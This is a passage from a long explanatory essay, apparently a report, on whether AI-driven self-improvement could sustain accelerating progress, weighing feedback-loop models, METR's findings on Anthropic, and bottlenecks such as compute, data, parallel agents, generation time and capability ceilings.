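A main loop of 0.6 would therefore be enough if the two revenue loops added more than 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate how much those two loops add. The link from capability to budgets is also looser than the formula implies, because AI companies still fund much of their spending with investors' money, and investors respond to expectations as well as revenue.

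A calibration for one company also leaves out what companies learn from each other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes each developer by a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above one, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and below one its effects die away. Two laboratories might each have a reproduction number of 0.7 when working alone. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, through publications, shared tools or staff who change jobs, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1 and could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

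### The case that the loop is too weak

The futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps improve itself but doubts that this will lead to runaway improvement. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he uses Cunningham and colleagues' model to conclude that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology.

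His estimate is much more pessimistic than theirs, in which the loop falls short by less than a factor of two if one takes the staff survey at face value. The budget method helps explain the gap. If running AI takes up a tenth of a company's research spending and γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, the loop is five to ten times too weak. A modest view of AI's usefulness gives a similar result, because a loop that weak would mean that 16 points on the index had raised total research effort by only 30 to 60 percent. That is hard to reconcile with the largest claims from Anthropic's staff, but not with METR's survey from May, in which people estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

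Naam's wider case, as Noahpinion sums it up, has four parts:

- OpenAI's data show AI automating only short stretches of the research process.
- Research has diminishing returns, so each gain in capability should buy a smaller speed-up than the last.
- Keeping up the pace therefore takes exponentially more compute and money.
- There was no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating.

The second and third points are the drags that Jones described, and how strong they are depends on the disputed numbers. The first may be the most useful, because it concerns what AI does for actual research. A model can score higher on benchmarks without completing longer stretches of work alone, and in that case a point on the index is worth less than 15 percent of research effort.

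Nathan Lambert, the researcher who reserves the name "recursive self-improvement" for growth faster than exponential, calls the present process "lossy self-improvement". The phrase suggests a signal that weakens each time it goes round, and Burtsev's model has a place for such losses. His reproduction number is:

reproduction number = (share of the gain that survives × potential gain) ÷ rate at which progress gets harder

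Suppose a better model could speed up research by 1.5 times the amount needed to offset the growing difficulty. If half of that gain disappears before the next model, the reproduction number is 0.75 and the loop weakens. Gains disappear when AI-written code fails its evaluation, when nobody has time to review a result, or when a good idea never makes it into the next training run. Removing people from the process doesn't necessarily help. Burtsev points out that a laboratory can keep nearly all of the gain with people heavily involved, if they check and adopt AI's contributions efficiently, and that a highly autonomous system can waste most of its output.

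Losses of this kind can also change. A company that notices reviewers holding everything up can train a model to review, and the surviving share may then rise quickly even if the underlying model is no more capable. A flood of AI-written code can also overwhelm a review process that used to work. Lambert's phrase fairly describes a weak loop, but the losses don't prove that the loop will stay weak.

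### What the doubling at Anthropic adds

Naam claimed in September 2026 that there was no sign of acceleration. METR's November report on Anthropic weakens that claim, at least for that company and for tasks that a program can grade. METR also said publicly that it saw no evidence of major obstacles to progress over the next twelve months, which thezvi takes to mean that strong diminishing returns have not appeared. But Infobae reports that METR said it had no confidence in its own conclusion, and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

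Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers from the doubling, in three steps, how much AI must be helping. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Progress in AI comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If the two had contributed equally and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and how much AI contributes to it are both uncertain.

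Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments doesn't grow any faster, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost to labour must keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress, the boost needed would be perhaps tenfold. She calls this estimate very uncertain but finds it striking that Anthropic's staff report a twelvefold gain.

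Cotra says a tenfold boost would be as if every researcher lived through ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. She expects the effect to compound and warns that simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Her third step reflects Jones's β, and Naam similarly argues that better AI may be needed just to maintain the pace. She and Naam disagree about whether AI's help will grow fast enough to increase the pace. Cotra's figures can be put into the calibration of Cunningham and colleagues. If labour and experiments matter equally, ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the research effort. That increase averages about 7 percent per point over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8, still less than half the threshold. Anthropic's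 newest internal models presumably score higher than Opus 4.8, which would lower the average further.

Recent gains matter more than the average, but the evidence on them is thin. In informal polls, the productivity staff reported with the newest internal model was twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Doubling labour raises research effort by about 41 percent, which meets the threshold only if the newer model is no more than about 2.3 points ahead. Anthropic's public models gained roughly a point a month between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, so a model several months newer was probably further ahead than that. These numbers suggest that the loop has become stronger but still doesn't sustain itself. However, they rest on polls that METR gave very little weight, and a higher estimate of the returns to research would reverse the conclusion.

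Others doubt the doubling itself or its cause. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions two sceptics, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves. Between them, they objected that Anthropic's redactions leave the public report short of hard evidence and that the company's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR has ruled out training compute as the cause, but if Anthropic's spending on compute for experiments has accelerated, Cotra's second step overstates how much AI must have helped.

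Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, has a different reply to the sceptics, which Noahpinion summarises. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by his account a model has now solved a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics in which AI advanced suddenly, because both reward enormous persistence in finding easy gains. If he is right, e could jump within a generation or two of models, and an average over past models would be a poor guide. The comparison holds best for the parts of AI research where results can be checked quickly and reliably. A proof checker can accept or reject each step, while a new way of training a large model may need an expensive run before anyone knows whether it works.

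Even a confirmed doubling would not show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on. In Burtsev's model, more money, compute or staff can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so a loop too weak to amplify anything can still produce very fast progress. A loop that has just passed the threshold may at first look like an ordinary speed-up, so the steepness of a benchmark curve can't distinguish the two. One would have to estimate, over several generations of models, how much each adds to research and how much harder the next gain has become.

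Passing the threshold would not guarantee continued acceleration either, because progress may get harder faster than AI gets more helpful. In Burtsev's example of a research approach with a limited stock of ideas, difficulty rises steeply as the stock runs down. If AI's help stays constant at twice the strength initially needed to amplify improvements, the loop amplifies them until progress has covered half the distance to the limit, and then damps them. A new architecture or scientific idea could extend the limit and start another period of acceleration.

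Forecasters thought a large acceleration was unlikely within a few years. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, was 8 percent. A doubling at one company falls short of a tripling, but it arrived in little over a year. If Cotra and Naam are right that keeping up a faster pace takes ever more help from AI, Anthropic's progress should slow again unless its models keep becoming much more useful to its researchers or it finds more compute.

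## What can hold the loop back

The equations so far treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough AI labour can make up for a shortage of anything else. Real research also needs chips, data, time and some work that only people can currently do. A shortage of any of these can hold back progress however many AI researchers a company runs, though some shortages would last much longer than others.

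### Compute for experiments

An AI researcher with an idea for training better models still has to test it, and tests use chips. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers and the same number of chips, each would have a thousandth of the compute. They could choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. How much this helps depends on how easily thought can replace experiments, which economists describe with a constant-elasticity production function:

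research effort = (w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

- K is compute for experiments and L is labour, whether human or AI, each as a multiple of today's amount.
- w is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarce input sets a limit.

Suppose the weights are equal and σ is 0.5. Then ρ is −1, and the formula becomes 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ K + 0.5 ÷ L). With compute fixed, doubling the labour raises research effort by a third, and unlimited labour only doubles it. Other values of σ give very different limits:

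| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 32× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | no limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is the source of the limit of 32, which shows that a real bottleneck can still leave room for an enormous acceleration. Such a limit would also be hard to detect early, because with ten times the labour, an elasticity of 0.83, which implies a limit, gives nearly the same result as an elasticity of 1, which does not.

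Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the staffing and compute choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company buys the cheapest mix of staff and compute that gets its research done. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using more than 1 percent more compute per employee, σ is above 1.

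Their estimate of σ depended on how they measured compute. Using the raw amount of calculation, they got 2.58, which makes labour and compute easy substitutes. Using the number of experiments a company could afford to run at close to the size of the leading models, they got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

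The two answers differ because leading models kept growing, so each experiment near the frontier needed more compute. A unit of compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that compute can substitute for labor. But the cost of an experiment near the frontier rose faster than wages, and companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as they would if nothing else could replace it.

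Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rest on only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute in every case, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant in the calculation they use to show that such experiments are essential. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which is hard to reconcile with a third even if the definitions differ. Whitfill and Wu also report that their results hold up qualitatively under other assumptions, but one way of calculating compute prices lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1. With equal weights, an estimate of 0.89 would limit the gain from labour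 to about 325 times, so other obstacles would probably matter first.

The limit also depends on which input is scarce today. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a commenter imagines a company with today's chips but only one researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times slower than an ordinary employee. Someone there could use the same formula to argue that billions of superintelligences would be only a few times as productive as Bob. The argument fails because Bob has far more compute than he can use, so compute's weight, w, should be very small at his company. When σ is 0.5, the limit is 1 ÷ w, so adding labour alone can raise output tenfold if w is 0.1 but by only 11 percent if w is 0.9.

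If compute already has a large weight, even an elasticity of 1 greatly weakens the loop. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts the weight at about two thirds, which cuts the returns to research from AI labour to roughly a third of their original value and leaves them below one. By the same arithmetic, even the highest estimate from recent algorithmic progress, 2.1, would fall to 0.7. The post proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets, which would measure the effect of compute far better than company accounts can.

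Forethought's reply to the whole argument is that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more and more experiments of a given size. This helps only if the company stops enlarging its models. If algorithms become twice as efficient and the company uses the saving to train a model with twice the effective compute, each near-frontier experiment also needs twice the effective compute, so the company can run no more of them than before. AI researchers could still make progress by getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

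A shortage of compute would slow progress rather than stop it, because the supply of chips is growing. If σ is 0.5 and AI labour is practically unlimited, research effort doubles once and then grows exactly as fast as compute. Compute has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. If that continues and returns to research are one, algorithmic efficiency would grow at the same rate, which is close to its historical pace. The bottleneck would last until chip production sped up, which requires factories and power stations.

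### Gains that need larger training runs

Small experiments can replace large ones only if they lead to the same conclusions. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that small and large experiments lead to different conclusions about the most important improvements of the past decade.

An earlier study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of that gain by removing improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that training would be 21.7 times as efficient, but the improvements overlapped, and together they made it only 7.9 times as efficient.

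They then trained models of several sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. They mainly compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023 gives a factor of several hundred. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data also helped more at large scale. The switch to the transformer and this rule together account for 88 percent of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

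A fixed set of algorithms can appear to keep improving just because people use them in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculate this effect for a series of increasingly large models with the same design. The models' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against the LSTM, but it doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary transformer, because nobody has discovered anything new. Some of the past progress that economists attribute to research effort may therefore have come from bigger training budgets, and it would end if the budgets stopped growing.

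Limited compute would also make new algorithms harder to find. An idea that doesn't help a small model, or even makes it worse, might still be valuable in a large one. A thousand AI researchers restricted to small runs would discard it. Small experiments are the main way labour could substitute for compute, so this strengthens the case for a compute bottleneck.

However, the experiments used models with at most 29 million weights. The figures for 2023 come from extending the curves to training runs about a million times as large, so a small error in a curve's slope could produce a large error in them. The study also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major part of training. If the pattern has continued, a halt in the growth of training compute would slow algorithmic progress for as long as it lasted but wouldn't stop it, because the improvements that work equally well at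 every size would still be available, though they added up to less than a factor of ten in the experiments.

### Information that research cannot produce by itself

Better data may explain much of the progress credited to algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) used small models to compare improvements in model design since GPT-2 with improvements in training text. GPT-2 learned mostly from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about 9 billion tokens in the open version of that collection. Newer collections cover the whole internet and use a trained classifier to keep the text most likely to improve a model. On what Patel and Han call a naive interpretation, most progress between 2019 and 2024 came from the data. But transformers have a much smaller advantage at small scale, so a test on small models may undervalue design. Epoch AI's *The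 least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that both explanations may be right, with better data accounting for most software progress and a few algorithms whose benefits depend on scale providing much of the rest.

If training data is the constraint, AI can still do much of the work, because choosing and cleaning text is a software problem. Information that nobody has written down is harder to obtain. A model can't work out how a particular hospital hands over patients at night just by reasoning about medicine for longer, and it can't learn how customers react to a new product before the product exists. Self-play worked for Go because the rules contained all the information the program needed.

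Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines the objection that AI would need millions of records of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Its author looked hard for a strong bottleneck and remained sceptical that any would stop an explosion from accelerating, but accepts that data would slow it down. One reason to doubt the objection is that it assumes future systems will need as many examples as present ones. Getting them to learn from fewer is an ordinary research problem that automated researchers could work on.

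AI research may be among the jobs least short of data, because researchers can produce more by running code. That takes compute, so for the self-improvement loop a data shortage partly becomes a chip shortage. In other fields the data shortage could last much longer. Cunningham and colleagues give this as a possible reason why AI might surpass people at optimising algorithms but not at other practical work.

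How long the shortage lasts would depend on the job. A company can record within months how its programmers work. A school that wants to know whether a new way of teaching reading helps children five years later must wait five years, however many AI researchers analyse the results. It can learn more in that time by trying a hundred methods at once, but this doesn't shorten the wait.

### Many copies of the same researcher

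Even with plenty of chips and data, a million AI agents doing research might not discover much more than a thousand would. In an October 2026 review, Naam argues that running more agents in parallel mainly makes AI faster. Agents can work through many separate problems at once, but he thinks adding more helps much less when a problem is too hard for any one of them.

He compares this with the assumptions in models of an intelligence explosion. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers. In a 2026 paper, Alan Chan and colleagues assume a larger effect, in which doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Avoiding duplicated effort would not be enough to produce that gain, because each new researcher would also have to make the others more productive.

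Real returns could be far lower. If output grows as the square root of the number of agents, doubling output takes four times as many agents. If it grows as the number of agents to the power 0.1, doubling it takes 1,024 times as many. Returns are weaker still if they are logarithmic, so that each doubling of the agents adds the same amount. Suppose each doubling adds 0.2 to a research effort that starts at 1, and keeping up the pace of progress requires 10 percent more effort with each doubling. The first doubling raises effort by 20 percent, which is more than enough. After five doublings effort has reached 2, so the sixth raises it by exactly 10 percent, and every later one falls short.

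Naam finds that the clearest evidence on larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse, though he wishes there were more of it. One of his figures comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold but experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held generally, doubling the number of experiments would take more than a thousand times as many tokens. But the number of experiments also depends on how many chips are free, and agents may have used the extra tokens to design better experiments. The figure is at least as much evidence of a compute bottleneck as of weak returns to agents.

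OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result seems to suggest the opposite, because about 10,000 agents worked on that problem for 88 hours. Naam replies that this is only the number of agents OpenAI ran. To know what the additional agents contributed, one would need to see how far 100 agents get. Running 10,000 certainly saved time, since a single agent would need about a century to do as much work.

Running more copies of a model helps a lot on some problems and hardly at all on others, depending on how likely each attempt is to succeed. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 100 independent attempts succeed 63 percent of the time and 1,000 succeed almost always, so another 9,000 would add almost nothing. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance, 10,000 attempts succeed only 1 percent of the time. And if the solution needs an idea that the model would never have, no number of copies will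 find it. A better model changes which problems fall into each group, so it can solve some that more copies of the old model can't.

Large groups of agents can also perform worse than smaller ones. *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, an article in the Croatian technology publication Bug, reports an experiment by researchers linked to NTT Research and Harvard in which agents had to identify a national flag, with each agent seeing only part of it. Groups did best with 16 agents. Smaller groups had too little evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members kept confirming one another's guess. The game required the agents to agree, but research often doesn't, because somebody can test a training method that two groups of agents disagree about.

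Developers are already working on this problem. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI used to give its agents a fixed hierarchy but now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, giving them tools to message each other and encouraging them to reach goals together. The agents then organise themselves. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that breakthroughs are more likely to come from groups of agents that think differently than from a single superintelligent one. Naam's evidence applies less to such groups than to copies of one model, which tend to share the same blind spots.

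Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the ability to use many researchers at once as a technology that improves in its own right. It still predicts that automated research will lead to an explosion, but argues that forecasts of the date are incomplete without knowing how fast this ability grows. Present evidence suggests that weak returns to extra agents would slow the loop but not stop it. The problem could ease within a generation or two of models if training agents in groups works well, or last much longer if research problems can't be divided into parts.

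### The time one generation takes

Each trip round the loop also takes time. Training a model takes months, and building new chip-making equipment takes years. Ord calls the length of one trip the generation time, and he shows that whether growth can reach infinity at a finite date depends on it. The equations in which growth does so treat improvement as continuous, with each tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next, but in practice a new model has to exist before it can help.

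Once improvement comes in steps, growth to infinity in finite time requires two things:

- The generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about dividing a journey into endlessly many parts.
- The gains must add up to more than any limit, although each gain may be smaller than the last. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

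Neither condition can make up for the lack of the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth trip round the loop takes 1 ÷ n^1.01 years and adds 1 ÷ n to capability. All the trips together take about 101 years, and the gains add up without limit, so this loop meets both conditions and its capability reaches infinity at the end of that time. For the first decade, though, it adds only about one unit a year.

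In the other example, the nth trip takes 1 ÷ n years and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it becomes 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth trip, just over two years in, it has 620 digits. The first thousand trips take 7.5 years and the first million take 14.4. But the loop fails the Zeno condition because its generation times add up without limit, so at any given date it has made only finitely many trips and A is still finite.

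A loop that never reaches infinity can still pass every level that matters to people within a few years, so failing Ord's test doesn't mean progress will be slow.

A minimum generation time has a more practical effect. Ord recounts a 1985 model in which Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, supposed that AI researchers take over the improvement of computer chips and run on the chips they improve. Each doubling of chip speed makes the researchers twice as fast, which halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, infinitely many fit within four. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five still take almost four years. After that, progress stops accelerating, but chip speed still doubles every month, which multiplies it about 4,000-fold a year.

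Ord doubts that generation times can get near zero. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that loop soon runs out of improvements unless the model changes too. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. He thinks growth could plausibly hold steady at the pace of human research, then accelerate as AI shortens the loop, then hold steady at a much faster pace once the loop can't get any shorter. Growth might plateau after that.

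Of these obstacles, a minimum generation time is the most certain to exist and perhaps the least reassuring. It permanently stops the acceleration, but progress continues at the speed the shortest possible loop allows. Ord points out that research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, would fit a decade of progress into each year.

### Steps that AI does not improve

The last bottleneck comes from the unevenness of AI's help. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system whose overall efficiency, A, depends on two algorithms with efficiencies A₁ and A₂. Both are necessary and their compute costs add up, so:

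1 ÷ A = 1 ÷ A₁ + 1 ÷ A₂

Suppose two algorithms each use half the compute, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second ten times as efficient cuts total compute use to 55 percent of the original, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Doubling the second algorithm's efficiency again raises overall efficiency by less than 5 percent. Even if the second algorithm needed no compute, overall efficiency would only double, the same limit as in the example with unlimited labour and fixed compute.

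Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. While the second algorithm still takes a lot of computation, improving it speeds up the research that produces further improvements, and the loop may pass the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Once the second algorithm takes little computation, progress stalls until AI or people improve the first. A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to perfect. If a low-level routine already runs at half the chip's maximum speed, research can at most double its speed.

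They expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, as in making models less expensive to run, and least with new architectures, where tests take many. This could limit progress if the past is a guide, because Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 percent of the efficiency gains they reconstructed to a single change of architecture, from the LSTM to the transformer. AI might make everything around the transformer more efficient without finding the architecture that replaces it. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic could also be a temporary gain of this kind, and a year of data is too little to rule that out.

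A stall lasts until AI can do the missing step, so its length depends on how quickly AI learns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this learning in a model of research made up of tasks that can't easily replace one another. In the model, better technology gets more AI work out of each chip and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do, although this share never reaches zero.

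AI can greatly speed up a project that still needs people if the human steps take a small share of the original time. If AI makes every other step instantaneous, the project finishes five times as fast when the human steps take a fifth of that time, and a hundred times as fast when they take a hundredth. As the human share shrank, people would slow progress less, but they would still matter. If the share stopped falling at a fifth, the speed-up could not exceed fivefold, however cheap AI became. Nobody has yet measured how quickly this share is falling. The failed attempts at complete research projects suggest that choosing what to try and judging the result will be among the last steps AI takes over.

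## What a ceiling on capability would be

A ceiling on capability is a level that AI keeps approaching but never passes, however much time and compute go in. It differs from bottlenecks such as slow experiments, scarce chips and steps that only people can do, which may slow AI's progress for years without ever stopping it.

### Why early progress does not reveal the ceiling

The usual model of growth towards a ceiling is the logistic equation, which Ord builds by subtracting a term from exponential growth:

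rate of change of A = k × A − k × A² ÷ K

Here A is capability, k is the growth rate at the start and K is the ceiling. The subtracted term is tiny while A is far below K. It cancels half the growth when A reaches half of K, and all of it at K.

Suppose capability starts at 1 and at first doubles every year:

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling at 10,000 | Ceiling at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
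| 4 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64.0 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

After four years the curves differ by less than 2 percent, which ordinary measurement error would hide. When a logistic curve has reached a given percentage of its ceiling, it falls short of the exponential by roughly that percentage. Someone who can only detect a shortfall of 5 percent or more therefore learns nothing about the ceiling until capability reaches about 5 percent of it. The asymptotes that researchers fit to reinforcement-learning runs are more trustworthy, because those runs had already covered most of the distance to their ceilings.

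Overlooking a ceiling can lead to absurd forecasts. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, notes that world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and that a famous 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations now projects that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. But we can know that a curve must eventually bend without knowing where. A commenter on *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of the case for superintelligence, points out that mould in a fridge and a nuclear explosion both follow S-curves.

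### Six kinds of ceiling

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling, which may lie at very different heights:

- Intelligence itself. A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world, and it could not win at chess with only a king. This ceiling very probably lies above people. As Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity*, it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to come close to it.
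- Physical resources. The solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and reaching the others would take a very long time. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so this ceiling is far above people too.
- The type of hardware. The best possible silicon chip may fall well short of what physics allows. Thorstad notes that transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. But companies can also use more chips, and silicon already runs programs that beat everyone at chess, so this ceiling probably lies above people in most skills.
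- The type of algorithm. Even the best neural network may make poor use of its compute. Today's training methods might never produce a system that picks up a new job from a few examples, as a good employee does. The brain shows that some network can do this, but not that these methods would find it. In such skills, the ceiling could be below people.
- Training data. People never write down some of what they know, such as how bread dough should feel when it is ready. A system could stay below an experienced baker at this while knowing far more chemistry.
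- Flaws in the starting system. If an AI mistakes longer code for better code, it may choose its successors by the same standard. The loop could then stall almost immediately, at a level well below people.

Only the limits of intelligence and physical resources apply to every possible machine. Researchers can get past the other limits by changing the chips, the algorithms, the data or the starting system, so AI might be stuck at one of them for a few years and then pass it.

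Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated how much greater intelligence can speed up research. Software agents chose which experiments to run, and more intelligent agents picked the most productive one more often. An agent that did so 90 percent of the time finished at most 8.9 times as fast as one that did so 10 percent of the time and otherwise picked at random. An agent that always picked the most productive experiment was only 2 to 12 percent faster than the 90 percent agent. Even this perfect agent needed 902 units of time when each experiment took 100 units, compared with about 9 when each took one. The speed-up is limited because the simulation defines intelligence as choosing well from a given list of experiments, while a more intelligent researcher might also invent a faster one.

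### An explosion that ends in a plateau

The explosion that Ord finds plausible has four phases: steady growth at a human pace, acceleration, much faster steady growth and finally a plateau. Because the acceleration ends well before the growth does, someone watching only the growth rate could mistake the start of the third phase for a plateau, although progress would then be at its fastest. The real plateau might also come with little warning. If capability doubled every month in the third phase, the 5 percent shortfall would appear only about four months before capability reached half its final level.

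### The same progress on different scales

Whether progress levels off can depend on the measure. In chess, players have Elo ratings, and a lead of 400 points makes the odds of winning ten to one. Suppose a program gains 100 points a year on an opponent who never improves. Leaving draws aside, the results are:

| Years | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
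| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Ord uses chess to show why calling progress simply "linear" is misleading. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so when the rating rises in a straight line, the odds of winning grow exponentially and the chance of winning levels off.

Reliability works similarly. A system that gets 90 percent of its tasks right fails about once in 10 tasks. At 99 percent it fails about once in 100, and at 99.9 percent about once in 1,000. The percentage seems to level off, while the number of tasks between failures grows tenfold at each step. If the system became perfect, the percentage would stop at 100 but the number of tasks between failures would be infinite. Ord borrows a term from physics and calls this a coordinate singularity, meaning an infinity that comes from the choice of scale.

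He thinks METR's time horizon has a similar property. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on that kind of task, but the model might still learn slowly or lack originality.

A benchmark that stops at 100 percent can make progress appear to level off even when models' abilities do not. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that AI research has diminishing returns, citing yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, that fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But each MMLU question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25 percent and leaves only 75 points to gain. At 16.1 points a year, models would have gained all 75 in under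 five years, so the yearly gains had to shrink regardless of how fast the models' abilities were improving.

Rising costs are still a reason to expect slower progress if budgets stop growing, but a test on which models already score near the maximum can't show how much slower. A flat score is better evidence of a ceiling when models still fail questions that people can answer.

### The floor under prediction error

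Scaling laws contain a limit of a different kind. They are formulas that predict how a language model's error falls as the model and its training data grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this one:

loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the loss measures how poorly the model predicts the next token. For Chinchilla, the paper's own model, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. A loss of 1.94 is equivalent to choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Unlimited weights and data would remove the last two terms but leave the 1.69, which is equivalent to choosing among five or six.

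The formula includes that irreducible term because text is partly unpredictable. If a stranger writes "my sister's name is", no amount of intelligence reveals the name. The term's value is uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula and estimated it at about 1.82.

A model can become far more useful while its loss hardly falls. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether a proof works, and a better model gives the right token a probability of 90 percent instead of 10. The average loss falls by about 0.002, or roughly a tenth of one percent, but the model now usually gets the decisive step right. Reinforcement learning, which this formula doesn't cover, can then improve the model further.

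Thorstad uses scaling laws to argue against explosive growth, since each further cut in the loss takes a disproportionate increase in compute. This is true of the loss, but it doesn't establish how fast usefulness grows.

### Chalmers's case for superintelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument in explicit premises, so that critics would have to say which one they deny:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight.
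2. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any person. People will probably have built the first system by a method they can extend, for example by improving its learning algorithm.
3. Soon after that there will be superintelligence, AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each system can design a better one, as Good argued.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each later one. He also says that "defeaters", such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest in continuing, could prevent these steps.

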